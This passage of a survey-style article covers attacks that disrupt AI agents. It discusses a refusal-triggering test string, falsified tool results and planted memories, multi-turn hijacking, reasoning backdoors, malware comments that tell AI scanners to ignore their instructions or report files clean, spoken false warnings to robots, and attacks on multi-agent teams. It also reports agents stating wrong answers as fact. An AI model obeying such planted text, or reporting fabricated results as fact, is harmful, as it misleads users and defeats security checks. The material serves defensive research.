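Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their material. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a blog. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it.

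But the string was less dependable on web pages than in a developer's test. Aphyr found that it worked only when the page marked it as computer code, not in ordinary paragraphs or page headers. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so a newly added string might not work for days. An attacker who pasted the string into a product review could not have controlled how the page marked it up or when Claude fetched a new copy.

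Frichette also mentions a case where the string appeared in malware, but gives no details. It was probably meant to stop analysts from using Claude to examine the program.

The string could also have helped someone avoid an automated check. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a system that asks a model to assess a design document or source code. If the submitted file contained the string, the model would stop before calling any of the tools that perform the checks. The record of that stop could look like a normal completion, so someone reading the results might believe the file had passed when nothing had examined it. Olejnik recommends recording such a file as "assessment incomplete" and checking it in another way.

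Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had changed the behaviour so that the string no longer triggered a refusal. Refusals still occur, however, and can still persist in a conversation. In a later version of its documentation, which includes example code for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal. An attacker could try to cause one with text that a classifier would flag as dangerous, although this would be less predictable than using a string designed to trigger a refusal.

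### Fixing a trigger without fixing the agent

The passages of arithmetic and the test string ended output without leading the model to conclude that its task was complete, forbidden or impossible. Because they contain no instructions, they could still stop an agent trained to distrust instructions in web pages, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands could miss them.

These triggers are easier to remove than persuasive text, though. An attacker can word a false claim about missing work in many ways, and a developer can't block them all. The Claude string was a single known sequence of characters, so developers could protect an agent just by filtering it out of tool results, and Anthropic could disable it for everyone.

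Anthropic could also have avoided the problem by giving developers a setting for test refusals outside the prompt, where a web page could not have changed it. This would work even if, as David C argues, a language model cannot separate instructions from data, because a test feature does not have to depend on text that the model reads.

R1 is harder to fix everywhere because DeepSeek published the model and other companies run their own copies. DeepSeek can change its own service or release a better model, but each of those companies has to update its software or replace its copy. Adding the missing marker after an empty answer might be enough and would not require retraining, but it would not help against the 109-token attack, which fills the answer field with irrelevant reasoning.

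Removing a trigger also does not fix any weakness in the harness. The change to Tom's software blocked one string, but a refusal with another cause could still have ended a session without an error message. If the harness had reported the refusal and the page the agent had just read, finding the string would probably have taken far less than twelve hours.

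## False steps and gradual drift

An agent that stops early or runs for hours gives its user a reason to investigate. An attacker can avoid this by letting the agent finish on schedule but making its reasoning go wrong. The attacker might plant a false premise, a wrong intermediate result or a false memory, or push the agent slightly further off course at every turn. The user then receives an answer that doesn't look unusual.

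### A wrong exchange rate at step 2

Suppose a user has €2,000 for a five-day trip to Japan and asks an agent how much they can spend per day after paying for the hotel and trains. The true exchange rate is 160 yen to the euro, but an attacker controls the page where the agent looks it up, and this page gives 200.

1. The agent finds the prices: ¥160,000 for the hotel and ¥80,000 for trains, or ¥240,000 in total.
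2. It looks up the exchange rate and reads 200 instead of 160.
3. It converts the total to €1,200. The correct figure is €1,500.
4. It subtracts this from the budget, which leaves €800 instead of €500.
5. It tells the user that they can spend €160 a day. The correct figure is €100.

A user who follows this advice will overspend by €300. The agent made no further mistakes after step 2, but the subtraction at step 4 magnified the error, so a rate that was 25% too high produced a daily allowance that was 60% too high.

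| Later check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Repeat the division with a calculator | Repeats the error, because 240,000 ÷ 200 is indeed 1,200 |
| Convert €1,200 back to yen at the same rate | Repeats the error and returns ¥240,000 |
| Compare the total with the budget | Passes, with more room to spare than there should be |
| Ask a second model to review the record | Catches the error only if that model doubts the rate |
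| Look up the rate again | Catches the error if the second source is independent of the first |
| Compare with the hotel's own price in euros | Catches the error, because the hotel asks €1,000 and the agent calculated €800 |
| Have the harness reject rates far from yesterday's | Catches the error |

The last three checks work because they bring in information that the attacker doesn't control. A second model has only the same record to examine, and *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites evidence that models acting as judges tend to confirm a stated answer instead of checking the steps.

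An attacker also does better with an error small enough to seem plausible. At 16 yen to the euro, the trip would appear to cost €15,000, and the comparison with the budget would expose the mistake.

### How readily agents accept a false result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models tools that returned falsified results. When a web search returned a plausible wrong answer, the agents used it in 68.0% of cases. When it returned an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, they used it in 12.6%. With a tool that runs code, they used 35.5% of wrong numbers that were off by at most a factor of two, and 24.5% of those that were further off.

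Some of this trust is reasonable, because agents search for things they don't know or that may have changed. Adoption was highest for facts that change quickly, like an exchange rate. But false search results also replaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases where the model had answered correctly without the tool. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, switched to the false answer in 33% to 40% of such cases.

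The test closest to the budget example had six models look up a fact and then calculate with it. Accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results. The drop might be smaller if an attacker controlled only the lookup.

Whether correct information arrives later also matters. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, questions that required information from several Wikipedia pages, and scored its answers from 0 to 100.

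| What the searches returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct pages | 44.8 |
| Nothing useful | 22.3 |
| Wrong pages every time | 4.7 |
| Wrong pages on a related subject | 9.5 |
| A misleading page early, correct pages later | 39.1 |

The model did worse with persistent false search results than with no search results at all, but it mostly recovered from an early false result. The budget agent is in a worse position than that last row suggests, because it looks up the rate once and has no reason to check again, so no later page contradicts the first.

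### Seven manipulations and 1,500 pairs of runs

A false fact is only one way to disturb reasoning. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) divides reasoning into seven functions and presents manipulations aimed at each.

| Function | What the manipulation does |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of the premises | Adds false premises, confuses roles or supplies conflicting context |
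| Recalling facts | Offers plausible but wrong facts or misleading sources |
| Combining steps | Suggests shortcuts, reorders steps or adds incompatible claims |
| Calculating | Supplies wrong draft calculations or swaps expressions |
| Following rules | Reverses the priority of rules or invents exceptions |
| Settling on an answer | Pushes for an early conclusion or a single definite answer |
| Checking the answer | Discourages or forbids checking |

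Three small models each answered 500 questions twice, once with a manipulation in the prompt and once without. The questions covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and the models had no tools.

| Model | Correct without attack | Of those, wrong under attack | Share of all 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 119 | 31 (26.1%) | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 9 (10.0%) | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 133 | 24 (18.0%) | 4.8% |

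The middle percentages are more informative, because an attack can't spoil an answer that was already wrong or missing. They rest on few cases, though, and the models are far weaker than those in current agents. The models always chose the most likely next word, so repeating the same prompt would have given the same answer. But a harmless change of wording can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, and without a comparison with harmless rewordings, it is unclear how many of the 64 failures the manipulations caused.

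Ding and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly each function was present at each point. In correct runs without an attack, the signal for checking was on average about 4.2 times as strong as the signal for settling on an answer. In wrong runs, the ratio was about 1.1. This fits the idea that models go wrong when they commit to an answer and then barely check it. But the classifiers' training labels depended partly on whether the answer was right, which could have produced some of the difference.

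The analysis was much less successful at locating an attack. The function that changed most matched the researchers' target in only 15.2% to 16.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% by chance. Knowing the theory behind the attack didn't help much with repairs either. On 200 further pairs with the smallest model, a structured second review lowered the failure rate under attack from 76% to 71%, and a generic review lowered it to 72%.

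### Small pushes over many turns

An agent might reject one suspicious passage but give in to a series of milder ones. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such attacks, with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, including online shopping and office software. One language model plans the attack, a second writes the texts and revises them after seeing the agent's responses, and a third judges whether the attack has worked. An attack can last from 5 to 20 turns, depending on its type.

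In objective drifting, the type closest to disruption, a user might ask a shopping agent to find the cheapest suitable product. Product descriptions and search results then repeatedly suggest that brand matters more. None of them looks alarming alone, but the agent may end up choosing by brand. The other types are mostly forms of hijacking:

- Intent hijacking: a malicious user gradually persuades the agent to do something it would refuse if asked directly.
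- Tool chaining: a malicious user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking tool calls.
- Task injection: planted texts add a harmful task to the user's own and invent intermediate steps that seem to connect the two.
- Memory poisoning: planted texts enter the agent's long-term memory and influence a later task.

The next table shows success rates across six models, with each model weighted equally in the averages. The reminder defence adds an instruction to act safely or repeats the user's request at every turn. The detector is a separate model that looks for malicious text.

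| Attack | Lowest and highest rate | Average | With reminder | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 27%, 78% | 56% | 24% | 53% |
| Tool chaining | 73%, 96% | 91% | 72% | 54% |
| Objective drifting | 5%, 92% | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Task injection | 0%, 93% | 54% | 47% | 12% |
| Memory poisoning | 35%, 67% | 51% | 32% | 38% |

Averaged over the five attacks, the success rates were 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54% for Gemini 3 Flash, 60% for GPT-5.1, 66% for Llama 3.1, 78% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3. (The paper gives an average of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five separate results average 60%.) The success of objective drifting varied widely between models. It worked in 5% of cases on Claude and 74% on GPT-5.1.

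Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single-turn attacks don't reliably stop long ones. This is true of tool chaining and memory poisoning, but it seems too pessimistic for objective drifting and task injection, where the detector prevented roughly three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, the detector would be of little use if it also flagged many harmless product pages, and an attacker who knew about it could rewrite the texts to get past it.

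Spreading an attack over several turns helped the attacker. GPT-5.1 carried out the added task in 2% of cases after a single planted message and in 21.5% after the longer attack. On GPT-4o, the rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9%, while Claude resisted both attacks completely. Part of the gain may come from the longer attack's ability to adapt rather than its length, because the single message was fixed. As with LoopTrap, an attacker who has to plant the text in advance would probably do worse.

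### Planted memories

Claude never carried out an injected task, but memory poisoning still succeeded in 39% of cases, so resisting injected instructions does not guarantee protection against false memories. In these attacks, the agent reads an email, code or a product description that contains a false statement about the user's preferences. The memory software saves the statement and retrieves it for a later request on a related subject, as if the user had said it.

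In one example, the planted memories suggested that the user routinely automated uploads. When the user later asked the agent to post each line of a file online, it posted private data along with the rest. A false memory could also disrupt the travel budget. If the agent "remembers" that the user wants all conversions at 200 yen to the euro, every future budget will be wrong, even if every page the agent opens is accurate. The agent might notice the discrepancy if it looked up the rate again, but could attribute it to the user's preference.

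The detector helped less here than against objective drifting, perhaps because it searches tool results for malicious instructions and a false preference doesn't look like one.

### Backdoors that corrupt reasoning steps

An attacker who can influence a model's training can also plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger, such as a word or a style of writing. The model behaves normally until it reads the trigger. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys backdoors that affect reasoning and sorts them into three groups. Associative backdoors make the model skip its reasoning. Passive ones make it follow a planted rule that distorts the reasoning, and active ones teach it a flawed pattern through examples.

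An attacker can corrupt intermediate steps through training by adding the trigger to some worked examples and altering a step in each, so that the rest of the reasoning follows from the altered step to a wrong answer. If a developer trains a model on these examples, the model learns to make the same kind of false step whenever the trigger appears. The survey describes a version for agents in which the attacker alters records of multi-step tasks. Another version makes code-writing models produce programs that run but do the wrong thing.

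This requires a much stronger attacker than planting a wrong exchange rate. The attacker needs access to the training data or the model itself, enough computing power and well-made examples to establish the backdoor, and later a way to get the trigger into the model's input. Hu and colleagues consider the need for training data a severe practical limit. The most realistic route may be to publish a modified model for others to download. Some attacks in the survey avoid training by placing altered examples in the prompt, but the attacker then needs control over the prompt.

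A successful backdoor would also change which checks work. In the budget task, the page would give the correct rate, but the model would misuse it at step 3. Checking a second source would only confirm the rate. Repeating the division with a calculator would reveal the error, although it was useless against the false page.

### Do models repair an inserted error?

Two groups of researchers inserted errors directly into models' reasoning and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

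von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on problems that all nine had already solved. They interrupted a model's own correct reasoning, added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or unrelated text, and let the model continue eight times. They counted it as robust if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer. Most models achieved this on nearly every problem, although errors near the start did more harm. Two of the strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with some reasoning of their own in between.

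In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began models' reasoning with text that rambled, answered a different question or gave a full but wrong solution. Accuracy fell for every kind of text, by as much as 92% of its original level. When asked separately, the models could usually identify the off-topic text as unhelpful. In 29 of the 30 failures the researchers examined with one kind of off-topic text, the model reconsidered at least once, but it only rechecked details within the wrong line of thought.

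The different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, the models had a single false step to reject and their own correct steps to return to. In the study by Yang, Lee and colleagues, the models had to abandon everything they appeared to have written so far. The results of Zhang, Wan and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since their agent recovered when correct pages followed a misleading one. The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. Larger models generally recovered better in the study by von Recum and colleagues, but in the study by Yang, Lee and colleagues they did worse than smaller ones after a short off-topic opening.

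An attacker who controls a web page can't normally write into the model's reasoning, so tests with faulty tools are closer to what an agent faces. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times with tools they had deliberately made faulty. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, and in 6% to 26% they stated a wrong answer as fact. They usually admitted failure when they were denied access, but when they received incomplete data, they gave false answers as much as 38% of the time. An agent would have even less reason to doubt data that is complete and well formatted but wrong, such as an incorrect exchange rate.

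A model may not be able to fix an error even after finding it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four fairly small models solved fewer than 40% of problems even after being shown where the error was.

### Does longer reasoning help?

In several studies, models did better with more reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers rose by 8.3 percentage points when agents couldn't write out their reasoning. In tests by Yang, Song and colleagues, the reasoning version of one Qwen3 model adopted 57.7% of plausible wrong search results, while the ordinary version adopted 75.7%. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on tasks that benefit from step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary models.

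But the same study found the reverse on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also cites work in which reasoning models amplified their early errors instead of correcting them. Without an attack, asking for a few written steps in the study by Ding and colleagues raised the share of correct answers by 12 to 20 percentage points. On two of the four models, it also raised the share of wrong answers, by 6 and 8 points. Both shares could rise because those models declined to answer far less often when they wrote out their reasoning.

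Repairing an error also takes extra reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine models, and eight of them reasoned for 9% to 32% longer after a wrong step. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, took nearly five times as long, but it did the same after a harmless step.

Reasoning models often detect a problem but fail to act on it. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of answers containing a false search or code result included a warning to the user. Telling agents to verify conflicting results lowered adoption of false results from 40% to 30% for the code tool and from 75% to 70% for web search.

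A model's internal activity may contain signs of error that its answer does not. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on this activity to distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning, and it scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.87 when they were right. The researchers couldn't use the signal to correct the reasoning, but a harness that can read a model's internal activity could use it to decide when to ask for an outside check. This would mainly help with errors that the model can in some sense recognise, such as faulty arithmetic. It is less likely to expose a false exchange rate if the model had no way of knowing that the rate was false.

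## False danger signals that make an agent stop

An attacker can also plant harmless text that looks dangerous, unlike a false exchange rate, which succeeds because nothing about it looks alarming. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and take warnings seriously, so this text can stop an agent in the middle of a harmless task. Anthropic's test string also caused refusals, but only because Anthropic had given it that effect. A false danger signal works through its meaning, so an attacker can word it in many ways.

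*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces many mistaken refusals to safety training. Developers train a model to refuse examples of harmful requests, but those requests also contain harmless wording, which the model learns to associate with refusal. A model trained to refuse requests for help poisoning a dog might also refuse to say which foods are poisonous to dogs.

Separate filters, such as the classifiers that can interrupt Claude's replies, can make similar mistakes. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) gave an early description of how an attacker could use these false positives to cause a denial of service. The attacker's aim is the opposite of a jailbreaker's, which is to get a model to do what it should refuse.

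### Malware that carries text for AI scanners

Security companies increasingly use language models to inspect suspicious files. Some malware authors have responded by adding text for the model to read, often as a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. Finding such text in a file doesn't show that it worked on any scanner. Even if a scanner fails in a test, the text may not have made any real attack succeed.

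Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a malware sample that an anonymous user in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. The sample contained text instructing the model to drop its instructions and report that it had found no malware, which is a false all-clear rather than a danger signal. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the text and continued their analysis. The malware looked unfinished and printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone, so it may never have been used in an attack.

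The malicious packages of June 2026 were part of a real campaign in which attackers used a maintainer's account to publish Python packages that stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* counts 37 infected files across 19 packages. In the version described in Endor Labs' *Shai Hulud Hades wave hits six PyPI bioinformatics packages*, the main file began with a 99-line comment, and the malicious code followed on line 101. In the comment, which was disguised as a secret briefing, the attackers claimed that the model had no restrictions and asked for help with biological and nuclear weapons.

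Researchers give different accounts of the planted text. Socket, a security company that analysed the packages, thinks the attackers probably wanted to trigger a refusal, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. OSV's vulnerability record *MAL-2026-5323* (2026) gives the same explanation for one package. But StepSecurity describes text that tells the model to ignore the code and report the package as clean. The companies may have examined different versions, since Zscaler lists two variants of the file.

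One informal test suggests that the comment could stop a model. *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a user on X asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the file, and the service paused the chat. The article calls the test unscientific, and it used a public chat service rather than a malware scanner. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's view that the comment could disrupt weak systems that feed the start of a file to a model, but that conventional detection methods still work. According to Zscaler, Socket detected this wave of packages on 8 June, so the comment didn't hide them from every analyst.

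ESET found a simpler attempt in a script that downloaded further malware, which UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET, which named the technique GuardBreaker, thinks the group wanted a model to stop before it reached the malicious code. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, adds that the group typically targets transport and energy, and that Ukraine's computer emergency response team had described the infection chain in July. ESET doesn't name any scanner that the comment stopped, and it infers from the comment itself that the group expected the target's defences to include AI.

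| Case | Somebody attempted it | It worked on some system | It changed the outcome of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, June 2025 | Documented | No, it failed on both models tested | No known attack |
| Python packages, June 2026 | Documented | One informal test, in which a chat paused | Not documented |
| GuardBreaker, reported August 2026 | Documented | Not documented | Not documented |

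*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) covers a larger collection, with 84 samples from four malware families gathered between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The collection includes false reassurance as well as alarm, so this isn't a rate for danger signals alone. In the earliest family, a comment told AI models that the file was harmless and needed no analysis. Over the next 15 months, at least four other attackers copied it word for word into nine scripts. This is poor evidence that the comment works, because copying it takes almost no effort.

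### Alarming comments and alarming code

Tests on code suggest that alarming comments have less effect on stronger models. In a small experiment in *Acoda* (2026), researchers added an example of a security flaw to code, where it would never run, and labelled it as dangerous. Two small models each refused to analyse the code in fewer than half of 30 attempts. The added text also told the models not to analyse the code, so that instruction may have caused some of the refusals.

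Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to stop. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), it recognised inert text, including references to weapons of mass destruction, as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests. When readable code contained functions that behaved like malware, it refused in all three attempts with one file and all five with another. But when the researchers scrambled similar code, the model analysed and explained the malware.

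An attacker may therefore not need a decoy to make some models refuse, because real malware already contains such functions. The paused chat with Fable is consistent with these results if a separate filter caused the pause. A request in a comment may trigger a weapons-content filter even when the model itself would treat the request as irrelevant.

As with the test string, a refusal helps the attacker only if the surrounding software treats it as a pass. If the refusal leads to further checks instead, as Zscaler and ESET recommend, the planted comment draws attention to the file. Fetterman also notes that the text has to be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it.

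### Robots that hear false warnings

A false warning gives the model a reason to stop the robot. Stopping the robot halts its work, so the attacker doesn't need other software to make a mistake too. The signs used in earlier experiments slowed robots by giving the model more to reason about.

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, a transcript of the microphone's audio, the conversation so far and a task, such as fetching a baby's bottle. It then chose from about 25 actions. The attacker could only add a short phrase to the transcript, in English or Chinese. Some phrases were orders to stop, and others reported a hazard such as an overheating motor.

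With an ordinary prompt, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% of trials on InternVL3.5, 70% on GPT-5 Nano, 71% on Gemini 3 Flash and 84% on Qwen3-VL. Selecting the top five raises these figures. Across all injected phrases, undefended models stopped for 9.6% to 40.4% of them, compared with less than 0.5% of trials without an injected phrase.

Orders to stop worked much better than reports of a hazard. Across all models and prompts, the best order stopped the robot 33.9% of the time, a report of an overheating motor 10.9% and a report of a spill 2.4%. Steinberg and Gal think the motor report worked better than the spill report because a model can look for a spill in the picture but can't see a motor's temperature. But a gas leak is also invisible, and a report of one stopped the robot only 3.8% of the time. That report more often led the robot to alert a person or acknowledge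 the warning, which seems sensible.

Three different warnings stopped the robot more often than one warning repeated three times. The different warnings stopped it in 79% to 98% of trials, depending on the model, and the repeated warning in 29% to 80%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, even though they all come from one attacker. They describe variety as two to eight times as effective as repetition, but in their main comparison it ranges from barely more effective to 2.7 times as effective.

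Safety training may not be the main cause of these stops. Steinberg and Gal also tested a copy of Qwen without the training that makes it refuse, and it stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. They attribute the stops to a more general tendency to follow instructions, which would also explain why orders worked best. The robot therefore probably stops for a different reason than a scanner refuses, although the attacker exploits caution in both cases.

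### Stops that return as acknowledgements and alerts

Steinberg and Gal compared an ordinary prompt with six that had an added defence. They measured how often the robot stopped, and also the disruption success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot stopped, alerted a person or merely acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. The table shows results for the five most effective phrases, averaged across the four models.

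| Instruction in the prompt | Stopped | Disrupted in any way | Lowest and highest disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 72% | 45%, 96% |
| Act only on registered voices | 58% | 70% | 44%, 100% |
| Compare the warning with the picture | 31% | 50% | 11%, 86% |
| Continue cautiously and alert the operator | 24% | 53% | 25%, 100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% | 14%, 100% |
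| Distrust all audio | 12% | 41% | 5%, 98% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings | 9% | 41% | 5%, 87% |

Instructing Qwen to distrust all audio reduced stops from 84% to 10%, but total disruption rose slightly, from 96% to 98%. In 88% of trials, the model acknowledged the warning instead of taking the next step in its task. With the same prompt and no false warning, Qwen still failed to continue in about two thirds of trials, so the attack accounts for only 31.5 percentage points of the disruption.

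Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it, which is true of Qwen and partly true of Gemini. When told to wait for three warnings, Gemini never stopped, but it still acknowledged the warning or raised a false alert in 39% of trials. Telling it to distrust all audio, however, reduced its total disruption from 77% to 5%.

Acknowledging a warning also does less harm than stopping, because the robot can continue on its next turn unless the attacker repeats the warning. In four-turn conversations with repeated warnings, the instruction to distrust audio kept the stop rate at or below 16.5% on every model, but the robot still failed to advance its task in 31% to 79% of the turns with a warning.

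### The cost of ignoring false alarms

The instruction to distrust audio also made the robot ignore real danger. With this instruction, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. GPT-5 Nano stopped for only 1.7% of false warnings, but it responded to only 0.6% of real ones. If a false warning uses the same words as a real one and the context doesn't distinguish them, the model can't ignore the false warning without also ignoring the real one.

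Suppose a robot receives 100 false warnings and 10 real ones, all worded identically. In the last row of the table, the robot also has a sensor that correctly detects whether the danger is real 90% of the time.

| Rule | Needless stops, out of 100 false warnings | Missed hazards, out of 10 real warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every warning | 100 | 0 |
| Obey half of them at random | 50 | 5 |
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 10 |
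| Follow the sensor | 10 | 1 |

The sensor lets the robot avoid most needless stops and most missed hazards, whereas without it the robot can reduce one only by increasing the other. Whether the sensor is good enough depends on how bad a missed hazard is. If one missed hazard does as much harm as $H$ needless stops, the total harm, measured in needless stops, is 100 when the robot obeys every warning, $10H$ when it ignores them all, and $10 + H$ when it follows the sensor. Following the sensor does the least harm when $H$ is between about 1.1 and 90.

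If a missed hazard could kill someone, $H$ is far above 90, and the robot should still obey every warning, including the attacker's. A sensor that is right 99% of the time would raise the upper limit to 990. If even that is too risky, the owner can make each stop less disruptive, for example by having someone nearby who can check the robot and restart it within seconds.

Models that interpret images tend to raise false alarms even without an attacker. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2025), the models tested recognised 70% to 100% of real emergencies but also misclassified 31% to 96% of safe scenes as emergencies. Correcting this tendency may cause models to miss some real emergencies.

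### Authenticating the source of a warning

Steinberg and Gal describe an attacker who hides a $5 loudspeaker behind a shelf in a warehouse. If the robot could detect that the voice from the loudspeaker didn't belong to an employee, it could ignore it. They acknowledge that someone with that much access could also unplug the robot. An attacker who broke into an online speech recognition service could reach many robots at once.

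Telling the model to accept only registered voices helped little, because a model that reads a transcript can't check a voice. Steinberg and Gal also tried marking each speaker in the transcript as verified or unknown, as separate voice recognition software might do. Across all phrases and prompts, this reduced InternVL's stop rate from 11.8% to 4.9%. It made almost no difference for GPT-5 Nano, and Gemini and Qwen stopped slightly more often.

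A more reliable system would check the voice before the text reaches the model and leave out unverified warnings. Steinberg and Gal recommend authentication at this stage but didn't test it. Authentication would block a warning from the hidden loudspeaker, but also one from a visitor who shouts that a child is in the robot's path. A recording of an employee's voice might still get through.

Authentication therefore avoids the dilemma only when every real warning comes from a known source, such as an emergency button or a smoke detector with its own connection to the robot. For warnings from strangers, a reasonable compromise may be for the robot to slow down and ask a person to confirm the danger, much as the cautious prompt in the experiment required. But Steinberg and Gal count every such request as disruption, so their results don't show how well this compromise would work.

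A malware scanner never needs to obey the file it examines. Only the analyst's request counts, and the harness can identify which text came from the analyst, even if the model can confuse it with text from the file. The company that provides the model has a harder problem, because if its filters ignored every dangerous request inside a code comment, people who really wanted help with a weapon could put their request in a comment.

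## Disruption inside teams of agents

A company might divide the vacuum cleaner comparison among five agents. A coordinator hands out the work, three researchers each read about one product, and a reviewer checks the draft. Each agent's output becomes part of another agent's context. If a planted page gives one researcher a false noise rating, the reviewer may notice a conflict with another source and send the draft back. But if the reviewer sees only the researcher's report, the false rating appears as another agent's finding, without any signs that the page was unreliable.

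A team of agents can correct an error or pass it on. In the relay experiment in *Breaking Agents*, agents often passed on a planted instruction.

### Attacks on images, messages and reasoning

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, attacked a team of seven agents that answered questions about pictures. A master agent divided the work among six specialists, in tasks such as object detection and image segmentation. Without an attack, the team answered about 60% of 5,984 questions correctly. The researchers then attacked it at three levels:

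- Perception: they altered the picture, the text or both.
- Communication: they added fake agents, planted false memories or shared instructions, or made agents wait for one another.
- Reasoning: they inserted false steps into an agent's written reasoning, replaced its tools with fakes or changed its role.

The table shows how often an attack spoiled an answer that the team had previously got right. The agents either alternated between reasoning and acting or made a plan first.

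| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, alternating | GPT-4o, alternating | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, planning | GPT-4o, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 57.7% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 29.5% |
| Text only | 55.2% | 38.2% | 53.3% | 35.3% |
| Picture and text | 60.8% | 43.2% | 59.8% | 38.7% |
| Fake agents | 60.7% | 41.8% | 53.3% | 35.5% |
| Agents made to wait | 65.0% | 49.0% | 71.8% | 41.5% |
| Fake tools | 76.7% | 64.2% | 69.5% | 46.2% |
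| False reasoning steps | 78.3% | 65.0% | 69.2% | 48.7% |

An attack on reasoning did the most damage in 13 of 15 combinations of model and working method. The exceptions were the two Qwen models when they planned first; for them, making agents wait did slightly more damage. False steps can also mislead a single agent, but in a team the other agents build on the result.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues think attacks on the picture or the text alone did less harm because other agents could often correct the error. For example, words pasted over a picture might mislead the agent that describes it, but the object detector's output would still be correct and would contradict the description. That contradiction may disappear if the attacker changes the picture and the text to agree.

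The evidence for this is limited. Combining the two changes often added only a few percentage points, and in 58.8% of the failures caused by perception attacks, several agents gave the same or matching wrong answers. Without a single-agent comparison, it is hard to tell how many errors the teammates corrected.

The researchers put instructions into the agents' prompts that made the agents more likely to wait for each other. The paper describes this as cutting the links between agents, though no links were disconnected. The instructions did more harm than adding fake agents in 14 of the 15 combinations, by about 7 points on average across all 15. The researchers' explanation is that agents can ignore a fake colleague's noise but can't replace the expertise of a real colleague they no longer hear from. Because the method relied on prompts, the result also reflects how readily these models follow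 instructions.

### Members who contradict each other

*TAMAS*, a benchmark that Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues published in 2025, covers attacks on teams of four agents in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. In the contradicting-agents attack, the attacker rewrites the instructions of two agents with similar jobs so that the agents give conflicting information. The attack succeeds if the team fails its task or produces harmful output. In a related attack, one "Byzantine" agent returns false results, nonsense or nothing.

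The researchers used two popular frameworks for building teams, AutoGen and CrewAI. The table shows their results averaged over ten models for AutoGen and seven for CrewAI, with 50 cases per model for each attack.

| Framework and set-up | Two contradicting agents | One Byzantine agent |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, with a coordinator | 10% | 44% |
| AutoGen, agents take fixed turns | 23% | 47% |
| AutoGen, each agent picks the next | 14% | 47% |
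| CrewAI, with a coordinator | 21% | 49% |
| CrewAI, agents take fixed turns | 33% | 58% |

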